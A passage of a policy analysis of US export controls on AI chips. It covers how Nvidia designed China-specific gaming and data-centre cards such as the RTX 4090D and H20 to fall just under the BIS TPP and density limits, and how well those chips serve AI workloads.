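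The photographs and listings are good evidence that the conversions happened, since gamers have no reason to want a card rebuilt this way. They do not reliably show how many cards were converted or who the customers were. A workshop with a few hundred cards could have been supplying university laboratories, small companies renting out computing time, or a larger AI developer.

Nvidia's accounts show no damage to its gaming business. Gaming revenue rose 15 per cent from the previous quarter, to 2.86 billion dollars, in the three months to 29 October 2023, and 15 per cent over the whole fiscal year, to 10.4 billion dollars. These are worldwide totals, so a fall in Chinese sales of one expensive card could easily go unnoticed. Nvidia disclosed that China and the other affected countries had contributed about 20 to 25 per cent of data centre revenue, but it gave no such share for gaming.

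Nvidia was more worried about logistics. It kept a large part of its products in Hong Kong warehouses and distributed them from there, including to customers elsewhere. The rule treats a delivery to Hong Kong like one to mainland China, so a controlled gaming card bound for a shop in Germany could need permission to pass through Hong Kong. Nvidia warned in its annual report that controls on more gaming products could disrupt sales in the United States and Europe. It had already moved some testing, supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong.

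### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia filled the gap in the Chinese market on 28 December 2023, 41 days after the rule took effect, by launching the China-only RTX 4090D. As with the A800, it had removed just enough from an existing product to pass the new test.

The card uses the same AD102 chip, but with 114 active blocks of arithmetic units instead of 128. The peak clock speed is unchanged at 2,520 megahertz, so TPP falls in proportion:

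- 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707

That is 2 per cent under the limit. Density is still about 7.7, far too high for a data-centre chip, but the consumer note now applies, so density no longer matters. By this arithmetic, Nvidia could have kept 116 blocks and stayed under the limit, with a TPP of 4,789. It may have wanted some margin because the companies that build the cards often raise the clock speed slightly. An RTX 4090D running at about 2,570 megahertz, only 50 more than standard, would reach 4,800.

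Everything else that a buyer would notice stayed nearly the same. The RTX 4090D has the same 24 gigabytes of memory and 1,008 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth as the RTX 4090, and uses 425 watts instead of 450. Nvidia also kept the price at 12,999 yuan. Nvidia estimated that games ran about 5 per cent slower, although the card had 11 per cent fewer arithmetic units. The smaller loss is plausible because a game's speed also depends on memory and the computer's main processor, neither of which had changed.

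How much the cut slows AI work depends on whether the task is limited by arithmetic or by memory speed. Training and other tasks that keep the arithmetic units busy would slow by up to 11 per cent. A chatbot that answers one user at a time would hardly slow down, because it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. A customer with a large job could make up for the cut by buying nine cards instead of eight.

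Because of the rule, Chinese buyers went six weeks without official supply and could then buy a card that was at most about a tenth slower. The rule also meant that BIS could expect to learn of any export of the faster model by a company that followed the rules, but almost no company had a reason to file a notice once it could export a nearly identical card without one.

### The RTX 5090 and the first RTX 5090D

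Nvidia launched the next generation in January 2025. It advertises the RTX 5090 with 3,352 trillion operations per second, a figure for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The dense speed is half of that:

- 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

This is 40 per cent over the limit. The die measures about 750 square millimetres, so the density is 8.9, barely higher than the RTX 4090's. Nvidia had used a closely related manufacturing process and got most of the extra speed from a bigger chip.

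The RTX 5090D, which came out in China at the same time for 16,499 yuan, has an advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 4,750, about 1 per cent under the limit. (Nvidia replaced it later in 2025 with a version that has less memory, the RTX 5090D V2.)

To comply this time, Nvidia had to cut the RTX 5090's TPP by 29 per cent. It needed to slow only the tensor cores, since they produce the highest result on these cards, and TPP is based on that result. The resulting RTX 5090D kept all 32 gigabytes of memory and all 21,760 of the general arithmetic units that do most of the processing in a game. Switching off blocks, as Nvidia did for the RTX 4090D, would also have removed more than a quarter of the card's ordinary graphics hardware. Reviewers found the RTX 5090D almost level with the RTX 5090 in games.

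This is closer to what BIS had said it wanted, a rule that limits AI performance without hindering consumer products. Chinese gamers lost almost nothing. But the cut also affected AI developers less than the 29 per cent figure suggests. Memory bandwidth stayed at 1,792 gigabytes per second, so tasks limited by bandwidth could run about as fast as before. The rule also did not require Nvidia to slow the usual kind of 16-bit training, which uses 32-bit totals. In that mode, the full RTX 5090 does about 209.5 trillion operations per second, which on its own would give a TPP of only 3,352, below the limit. Nvidia had to slow only the card's fastest modes, which use shorter numbers or less precise totals.

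### How a fixed limit ages

BIS has kept the ceiling for gaming cards at 4,800 while the cards have become faster. The table below shows the two fastest gaming cards in each of the last three series, excluding versions made for China. The figures for the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4080 Super are scaled from the speed of a related card, using the cards' numbers of arithmetic blocks and clock speeds.

| Series | Fastest card | TPP | Second-fastest card | TPP | Second card as share of 4,800 |
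|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 30 (from 2020) | RTX 3090 Ti | 2,560 | RTX 3090 | 2,277 | 47% |
| RTX 40 (from 2022) | RTX 4090 | 5,285 | RTX 4080 Super | 3,342 | 70% |
| RTX 50 (from 2025) | RTX 5090 | 6,704 | RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 75% |

The TPP of the fastest gaming card rose from about half the limit to well over it in one generation. The second-fastest card is still below the limit, and the RTX 5080's successor would need a TPP one third higher to cross it.

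How soon that happens depends on how much the second-fastest card gains with each generation. The estimates here are arithmetic on three data points, not a forecast, and they assume that new series keep arriving a little over two years apart. The card gained 47 per cent between the RTX 30 and RTX 40 series, and another gain of that size would take it past 4,800 in the next generation, around 2027. It gained only 8 per cent between the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series, and at that rate it would take four generations, until 2033 or 2034. At the compound average of the two gains, 26 per cent, it would take two generations, until around 2029.

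Only the large gain came with a change of manufacturing process, so the middle estimate seems the most sensible if Nvidia changes process about every second generation. But Nvidia also decides how far apart its cards are in performance. The RTX 5090 has 86 per cent more TPP than the RTX 5080, whereas the RTX 3090 Ti had only 12 per cent more than the RTX 3090. The export limit is unlikely to explain why the RTX 5080 is so much slower than the RTX 5090, since Nvidia could have made it a quarter faster and still stayed below the limit. Once the second-fastest card gets close to the limit of 4,800, however, Nvidia will have an obvious reason to keep it just below, because it could then sell a single model everywhere, including China.

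Gaming cards have fallen further behind the best data-centre chips. The RTX 3090 Ti had 51 per cent of the A100's TPP. The RTX 4090 has 33 per cent of the H100's, and the RTX 5090 has about 19 per cent of that of the B200, Nvidia's data-centre chip from the same generation, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000. A fixed threshold makes some sense if BIS wants to limit the total arithmetic that Chinese developers can buy, because an operation is worth as much on a gaming card as on any other chip, at least on paper. But if BIS wants to keep them a certain distance behind the leading American developers, a fixed threshold becomes stricter with every generation, and it now covers gaming cards that are further from the frontier than earlier cards it did not cover.

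## Which lower-end data-centre chips were caught, and why?

Nvidia's L4 is a small server card for running finished AI models and processing video. It has about an eighth of the H100's TPP, but its density puts it in the same tier, 3A090.a. Some older server cards have a higher TPP than the L4 but are in the lower tier or outside 3A090 altogether, because their larger dies make them less dense. Because the L4 is in 3A090.a, selling it to China requires an ordinary licence. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed it would deny these licences, but since January 2026 it has reviewed qualifying applications for slower chips, including the L4, case by case.

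### The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti

Nvidia's data sheet lists the L4's speed as 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 242.5 trillion without it. The die measures 294.5 square millimetres.

- TPP: 242.5 × 8 = 1,940
- Performance density: 1,940 ÷ 294.5 = 6.6

The L4 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,940, well below the 4,800 threshold. But a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in the upper tier if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2024 lists the L4 among its restricted products.

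The L4 uses the same chip design, AD104, as the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card that Nvidia launched two months earlier, in January 2023. The gaming card has 60 active blocks of arithmetic units and a peak clock speed of 2,610 megahertz, compared with 58 blocks and 2,040 megahertz for the L4. The RTX 4070 Ti therefore has a TPP of about 2,566 and a density of 8.7, both about a third higher than the L4's. Nvidia can nevertheless sell it in China without asking BIS, because the note for chips outside the data centre exempts it, as it does the RTX 4080. Without that note, 3A090.a would cover the RTX 4070 Ti as well as the L4.

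The two cards differ in ways that matter to someone running a data centre. The L4 draws 72 watts, has no fan and fits into a narrow slot, so a server can hold many of them. The RTX 4070 Ti draws 285 watts and needs a large cooler. The L4 also has 24 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the gaming card, so it can hold larger models. But its memory is slower, at 300 gigabytes per second against 504, so a chatbot small enough to fit on either card would probably answer a single user faster on the RTX 4070 Ti, which BIS does not control.

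### Other server cards

The table applies the same calculation to six more cards. The speeds come from the manufacturers' data sheets, without sparsity.

| Server card | TPP | Die area | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia T4 (2018) | 1,040 | 545 mm² | 1.9 | Neither |
| Nvidia A10 (2021) | 2,000 | 628.4 mm² | 3.18 | Neither |
| Nvidia A30 (2021) | 2,640 | 826 mm² | 3.2 | 3A090.b |
| AMD Instinct MI210 (2022) | 2,896 | about 724 mm² | about 4.0 | 3A090.b |
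| Nvidia L40 (2022) | 2,896 | 608.5 mm² | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | 1,940 | 294.5 mm² | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia L40S (2023) | 5,864 | 608.5 mm² | 9.6 | 3A090.a |

The die area of AMD's MI210 is an estimate from outside the company, but the chip would fall under 3A090.b at any area from about 490 to 1,810 square millimetres.

The L40S is the simplest case because its TPP is over 4,800, so its density makes no difference. It has the same AD102 design and number of active blocks as the L40, but Nvidia rates its tensor cores at twice the speed. That is enough to move it from the tier where exporters can send a notice to the one where exporters must apply for a licence.

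The A10 is the most awkward comparison for BIS because it is in neither tier, despite having a slightly higher TPP than the L4, the same amount of memory and twice the memory bandwidth. Its density is half a per cent below the limit of 3.2. That may be a coincidence, but BIS may have chosen 3.2 with a card like the A10 in mind, since the limits for the upper tier also fit the A100 closely.

### What density does to small, new chips

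Nvidia's move from Samsung to TSMC doubled the performance density of its small server cards, as it had for its gaming cards. The L4 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A10 in less than half the area, so its density is 6.6 rather than 3.2. That increase alone puts the L4 in the upper tier of 3A090, which does not cover the A10 in any tier. At the L4's density, any data-centre chip larger than about 243 square millimetres has a TPP of at least 1,600 and needs a licence.

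A manufacturer can get such a chip out of 3A090 either by cutting its TPP below 1,600 or by keeping its speed and using a larger die. For the L4, the first would take a reduction of nearly 18 per cent. The second would take a die larger than 606 square millimetres, which would put the L4's TPP of 1,940 outside both tiers. AD102, the design in the RTX 4090, measures 608.5, so Nvidia could switch off most of an AD102, sell it at the speed of an L4 and not need a licence. It later sold both kinds of card in China, the L2 with a lower TPP and the L20 with a larger die.

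The A30 shows how much a large die can help a chip avoid the controls. It is an A100 with 56 active blocks instead of 108, on the same 826-square-millimetre die, and the idle blocks still count towards the area used to calculate density. If Nvidia switched off six more blocks, TPP would fall to about 2,357 and density to 2.9, putting the card outside both tiers. It would still have a fifth more TPP than the L4, and its memory could still run at 933 gigabytes per second.

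A manufacturer can salvage a die with faulty blocks by switching those blocks off and selling the chip as a cheaper product. The density limits give it another reason to do this. But once the faulty dies run out, the manufacturer has to disable working blocks on good dies that it could have sold elsewhere at a higher price.

### Does BIS's case fit these cards?

In 2023, BIS justified controls on slower chips by arguing that a well-funded developer could train large AI systems by using more of them. The L4 fits this argument better than its size suggests. About eight L4s match the TPP of one H100, and together they are rated at 576 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The L4 also does more than twice as many operations per watt as the A100 or the A10. Density therefore identifies an efficient chip in this case, as CSET said it would.

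An L4 exchanges data with other chips at 64 gigabytes per second, through an ordinary expansion slot, while an H100 can do so at 900. A developer training a large model on L4s would need eight times as many chips and would have to pass results among them over these slower links. BIS gave no measurements of how well small cards train large models, and the interconnect limit that it dropped in 2023 would not have covered the L4.

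The L4 is much more useful for answering users' requests, because each card can hold a copy of a smaller model and work alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since put more weight on this kind of use. In January 2025, it wrote that China sought advanced chips for both developing and deploying AI models, and that such models could speed up military decisions and improve planning and logistics. This is a better argument for restricting the L4, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving the A10 and the RTX 4070 Ti uncontrolled, since both can do the same work.

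The limits make more sense as a way to hold China's data centres to the efficiency of older chips. A Chinese company can buy A10s, but they use about twice as much electricity as L4s for the same processing performance. That raises the cost of AI without preventing any particular use. BIS also did not seem to regard the L4 as urgent. When the government brought the 2023 rule forward for the fastest data-centre products, it left the original date in place for the L4 and the RTX 4090, even though the L4 is in the same tier as the H100.

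### Server processors with matrix units

The limits have also begun to reach central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system and most of its software. BIS probably did not intend this. Entry 3A090 lists graphics processors and several kinds of AI chip as examples, but not CPUs. CSET points out in a separate analysis of CPUs that the corresponding list for a lower entry, 3A991.p, does include them. But the list in 3A090 is not exhaustive, so a CPU that exceeds the limits still needs permission.

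CPUs have approached the limits because manufacturers have added units that multiply matrices. In most AI servers, a CPU hands this work to several accelerators, but moving the data takes time and the software is harder to write, so for some tasks it is simpler to run the model on the CPU. According to CSET, Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia processors with Xeons for some applications.

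CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found 13 Intel Xeons that appeared to be in the tier eligible for notice. It also found four chips that might need an ordinary licence: three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1. The D1 is unusual in this group because Tesla designed it to train neural networks, so restricting it would hardly be accidental.

Manufacturers seldom publish a CPU's speed in the form that the TPP formula requires. CSET calculates it by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, for example, has 64 cores, and each can do 2,048 operations per cycle at 8 bits. The result depends on which clock speed the exporter uses:

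- At 2.9 gigahertz, the top speed with all cores busy, the processor does 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of about 3,040.
- At 1.9 gigahertz, the guaranteed base speed, it does 249 trillion and has a TPP of about 1,990.

The processor's two dies have a total area of about 1,525 square millimetres. The higher speed gives a density of 2.0, which puts the processor in 3A090.b, while the lower speed gives 1.3, which puts it in neither tier. CSET uses the higher speed where the manufacturer publishes one and asks BIS for guidance. The notes to 3A090 specify the "maximum value theoretically possible", which supports the higher figure, but an exporter could reasonably want clearer guidance before shipping thousands of processors.

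According to CSET, if BIS exempted CPUs, Chinese companies would have more chips for running models and could move some of their scarce accelerators to training. Without an exemption, CSET expects Intel and AMD to make versions for China with the matrix units disabled. Intel did something similar when it disabled a set of AI-related instructions on its 2021 desktop processors, first in the chip's built-in code and later in the hardware. CSET also worries that Chinese customers will switch to domestic suppliers such as Loongson and HiSilicon for fear of losing access to American chips. China provided 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023, although that figure covers the whole company, not only server processors.

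The first of these outcomes seems the most likely. A company that buys a Xeon mainly to run databases loses little when Intel disables the matrix units, so a version for China would be easy to make and sell. BIS would then have kept AI performance out of these processors with little harm to everyone else, which it has not managed with the L4.

### Presumed to be an AI chip

An exporter with a data sheet can do these sums in a few minutes, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, often cannot. TSMC, for example, receives a design file describing the circuit layout, and it is hard to work out a chip's speed from a layout. The customer's contract may also forbid the foundry to analyse the file. A customer who wants to make a restricted chip can therefore understate its performance.

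In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a warning sign to look for. They had to investigate any product that would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used with most large AI chips. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the limits in 3A090, such as the L4, which has 35.8 billion transistors and ordinary graphics memory. The warning sign also did not work well for CPUs, since very few of them use high-bandwidth memory. In addition, a customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine several in one package.

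In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof for logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, which includes most recent phone and computer processors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The presumption doesn't apply to other exporters, so a distributor sending finished RTX 4070 Ti cards to China still classifies them by the ordinary test.

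The rule gave foundries and packaging companies three ways to rebut the presumption:

1. The designer is on a list of approved companies, or has "authorized" status, and supplies a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and density keep it out of 3A090.a.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the number of transistors is below a limit.
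3. A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and makes the same statement.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. Unlisted designers could also be authorized if they were headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries friendly to the United States, had no parent company in an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS meant this status to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval, and would remain authorized for only 180 days after applying. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS expected the extra time to result in 20 more approved designers.

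The transistor limit for the second and third routes rises over time, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory:

| Year of export | With high-bandwidth memory | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Under 30 billion | Under 30 billion |
| 2027 | Under 30 billion | Under 35 billion |
| 2028 | Under 30 billion | Under 30 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Under 30 billion | Under 40 billion |

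The dip in the transistor limit in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. The rule sets the limit at 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 or later, but mentions no increase for 2028. The increases make sense because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation. BIS has not scheduled similar increases for the TPP and density limits.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit on a square millimetre. This estimate can be much too high, so in close cases the foundry may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file. BIS chose these measures because a foundry can check them without relying on the customer. It considered a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

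That confidence seems too high. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. By simple proportion, a chip of the same design with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700, well over the threshold for 3A090.a. The actual figure would depend on how much of the chip the designer devoted to arithmetic, but a company set on evading the controls would favour arithmetic. A transistor count is harder to lie about than a TPP, but it is a weaker measure of what a chip can do. The foundry's statement would rebut the presumption, but the chip would still belong in 3A090.a.

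### The change of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS stopped accepting transistor counts for designers in many countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), the two routes that rely on these counts are unavailable if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a country that the 2023 rule covered, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The foundry or packaging company generally has to show that the designer is approved or authorized. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the same account more briefly.

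This seems to leave Chinese designers no way to rebut the presumption. Under the 2025 rule, companies with their headquarters or parent in China can be neither approved nor authorized, so the transistor count had been their only way to rebut it. A foundry making a phone processor for such a company would now have to treat the chip as an AI chip for data centres and apply for a licence, even if it had only a few billion transistors and a TPP far below 1,600.

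Under the same rule, a foundry or packaging company needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if it is shipping for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. A foundry therefore cannot avoid the requirement by sending the chips to be packaged in a country for which it would not normally need a licence.

The rules also affect companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which has many chip designers but is in neither of the country groups that qualify for authorized status. An Israeli company can still apply, but Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that did not already have approval.

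## How did the H20 stay under every limit and still serve AI well?

After BIS published the October 2023 rule, Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. Each falls less than 4 per cent below one of the limits in entry 3A090, so Nvidia could sell all three in China without a licence or a notice. The H20 became the most important of the three. It has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and neither TPP nor performance density measures memory.

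### Three chips, three limits

The specifications leaked in November 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* printed them with a warning that they were unofficial. The H20's figures turned out to be right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the same ones in *Together with SGLang*, and they work with H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs the chips on a very large scale. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, on Arthur Chiao's blog, gives the same 8-bit speeds for the L20 and the L2 as the leak.

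| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Density | Limit it stays under | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 608.5 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 294.5 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

The die areas assume that the H20 uses the H100's die, the L20 uses AD102 and the L2 uses AD104. FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* confirms AD102 for the L20. The H20 is outside both tiers with any die area over 740 square millimetres, so its exact area hardly matters.

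Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line", and the chips' small margins below the limits support that description. The L2 is an L4 slowed by a fifth, which brings its TPP below the level at which 3A090 begins. The L20 is an L40 slowed by a third. Its TPP is high enough for the lower tier, but its large die keeps its density just under the 3.2 limit. The H20's density of 2.9 is allowed only because its TPP is under 2,400, and if the chip were 1.4 per cent faster, it would fall into 3A090.b.

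To stay under the limits, Nvidia used a die nearly seven times as large as the H20's computing power required. With the H100's computing power per square millimetre, that much would fit on about 120 square millimetres.

The H20 had little computing power, but it had large, fast memory and a fast link to other chips. Tom's Hardware pointed out that it was slower at 16-bit arithmetic than the A30, which needs a notice under the same rule. But the A30 has a quarter of the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory and reads its memory less than a quarter as fast. Nvidia also restored the link between chips to 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's, because BIS had dropped the interconnect limit. Chiao's blog noted at the time that the new limits left room for chips with little computing power and fast data transfer, and gave the rumoured H20 as an example.

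### When memory sets the pace

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token for one user, the chip fetches each of the model's weights from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. That counts as two operations per weight, or two per byte if each weight is stored in 8 bits.

Generating text takes only two operations for each byte a chip fetches from memory, and both the H20 and the H100 can do far more. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), an analysis of servers with H20s, divides each chip's peak arithmetic by its memory bandwidth and finds that the H20 can do 74 operations per byte and the H100 about 590. The arithmetic units on either chip therefore spend most of their time waiting for data, and adding more of them would not generate text any faster. Engineers call this kind of work memory-limited.

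Reading a prompt is different because all its tokens are known in advance, so the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token. A 2,000-token prompt requires 4,000 operations per byte fetched, well above what either chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip reads. Arithmetic speed also limits training, because the chip again processes many tokens at once. Training needs about three times as many operations per token as reading, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the weights.

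When a chip generates text for several users at once, it reads each weight from memory once for all of them. Adding users therefore increases the arithmetic but not the weight reads, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, this happens at 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights (also called parameters) of 8 bits each. They take up 70 gigabytes, so they fit on a single H20 or H100. Dividing the chip's memory bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives the maximum number of tokens per second it can write for one user. Reading a 2,000-token prompt takes 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 operations, or 280 trillion. Dividing that by the chip's peak speed gives the shortest possible reading time.

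| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Ceiling for one user | 57 tokens per second | 48 tokens per second |
| Time to read a 2,000-token prompt | 0.95 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

The H20 starts its answer 0.8 seconds later than the H100 but then generates text 19 per cent faster, so it catches up after about 240 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. A 500-token answer takes 9.7 seconds on the H20 and 10.6 seconds on the H100.

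Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that one of the new chips was "over 20% faster than the H100" at running language models. Nvidia had produced only samples by then, and the figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, so it probably came from a calculation like this one. Later, people who wanted the H20 restricted repeated the figure as fact.

With many users, the H100 becomes faster. By the same calculation, an H20 can generate at most about 2,100 tokens per second for all its users combined. The H100 overtakes it at around 45 users and could in theory reach 14,000 tokens per second if its memory could hold enough conversations at once.

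These are ceilings, and real chips fall well short of them. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that an H100 generating text for one user with a model of about 7 billion parameters used 27 per cent of its peak memory bandwidth, while an L4, whose memory is much slower, used 79 per cent of its own. A larger model keeps the memory busier, but *RPU* (2026) still reports only 32 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on four H100s serving 32 requests at a time. The chips spend part of their time starting each small calculation and passing results to one another. If the H20 loses a different share of its bandwidth than the H100 does, its 19 per cent advantage could grow or disappear.

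The estimate also ignores the key-value cache, the data on the conversation so far that the chip must store and reread for every new token. The H20 does better here than the table suggests, because it has 26 gigabytes left after loading the weights, against 10 on the H100, and can therefore hold longer conversations or more of them.

Speculative decoding, a common technique, can exceed the ceiling. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens.

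### Measured speeds

The most detailed published tests of the H20 come from Ant Group, where Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with version 0.5.2 of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 4,096-token prompts, one server of eight H20s processed 16,500 prompt tokens per second, and a pair of servers used only for generating output produced 5,700 tokens per second each.

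The writing speed depends on how many requests each chip handles at once:

| Requests per H20 | Tokens per second per H20 | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 423 | 35 |
| 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 48 | 714 | 15 |

Going from 32 requests to 48 increases the number of users by half but output by only 6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the flattening to arithmetic and communication both nearing their limits. Output could have kept rising on a chip with more arithmetic capacity.

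Published results show how much more work faster chips can do when running DeepSeek's models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's own service on H800s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), from LMSYS, a research group that works on SGLang, reports a test with 96 H100s.

| Chip | Tokens read per second per chip | Tokens written per second per chip |
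|---|---|---|
| H20 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,060 | 714 |
| H800 (DeepSeek's service) | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H100 (LMSYS) | 6,540 | 2,790 |

The comparison is rough because the H100 test used prompts half as long and DeepSeek spread the writing over 144 chips, which leaves each chip more memory for conversations. Even so, differences in method are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold gap in writing between the H100 and the H20. The claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster may hold for one user, but not for a busy data centre.

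The H20 read prompts at almost a third of the H100's speed, although its peak arithmetic speed is only 15 per cent of the H100's. Counting only the multiplications by weights, the H20s in these tests ran at about half their peak speed and the H100s at about a quarter, because slower arithmetic units are easier to keep busy.

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. At those prices, the writing speeds in the table come to about 1.4 million tokens per dollar on the H20 and 1.3 million on the H800. A Chinese company that rented H20s to answer questions therefore paid about the same per answer as one that rented H800s, though it needed more than twice as many chips for the same output.

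Some operators pair the H20 with chips with the opposite strengths. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system in which H20s handle attention, the part of a model that rereads the conversation, and L40S cards do the heavier arithmetic.

A more recent test shows that the H20 still serves single users well. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on eight H20s of a later version, with 141 gigabytes of memory each. With SGLang and speculative decoding, they generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The best reported figure for the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, was 383.7, or 1.42 times as fast. LMSYS took that figure from another source, so the settings may differ, but the gap is much closer to the B300's advantage in memory bandwidth, 1.67 times, than to its advantage in peak arithmetic, about 46 times at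 the precisions used.

### How many H20s reached China

Nvidia had planned to start mass production of the H20 in December 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, the chip arrived later than expected, in 2024, and at first in small batches. In its case for restricting the chip, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Nvidia had made at least a million H20s by the end of that year.

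In April 2025, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP divides that by an average price of about $12,000 to get 1.3 million chips. Neither this figure, which is based on reported orders, nor the earlier production estimate counts deliveries, but both are good enough to show the scale. A million H20s at that price would have cost Chinese buyers $12 billion.

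IFP called the new orders, for 1.3 million H20s, more than six times as large as Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which then had 200,000 chips. That comparison counts chips, but those in Colossus do arithmetic faster. The H20s together have about the same arithmetic speed as 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus, but about eight times its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed matters more if the buyers wanted to train models, and memory bandwidth matters more if they wanted to run them.

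### The argument over restricting it

IFP made its case in April 2025, shortly before Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted the chip. It mainly argued that the controls dated from a time when running a model mattered much less to AI development than training it. Developers now use models to write large amounts of training data. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. The H20 is good at generating text for both purposes.

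Research on reinforcement learning supports the argument. In this training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Memory limits how fast the model can write attempts, while arithmetic speed limits how fast the weights can be adjusted. Yan and colleagues, who work at Ant Group and two universities, compared three clusters that each cost about $170 an hour to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished between 1.49 and 2.67 times as fast as the other two. Their models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but the two stages have the same limits in larger models, so a developer with some H800s left over from 2023 had good reason to buy H20s.

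The same experiments give the best evidence that the H20 is weak at training itself. Per dollar, the H800 was 3.12 times as efficient as the H20 at adjusting the weights, while the H20 was 2.72 times as efficient as the H800 at generating text. Adjusted for rental price, one H20 generated text about 95 per cent as fast as an H800 but trained a ninth as fast. Based on the data sheets, it should have trained a little over a seventh as fast. Yan and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating more chips.

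That makes training a large model on H20s expensive but still possible. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The H20 has one ninth of the H800's speed, so a developer would need about 18,000 H20s to do the same, at a cost of some $220 million. The developer would also have to connect them with less network equipment, since Ant Group's H20 servers have half as many external network links as the H800 servers it compares them with. Still, 18,000 chips is under 2 per cent of what Nvidia made in 2024.

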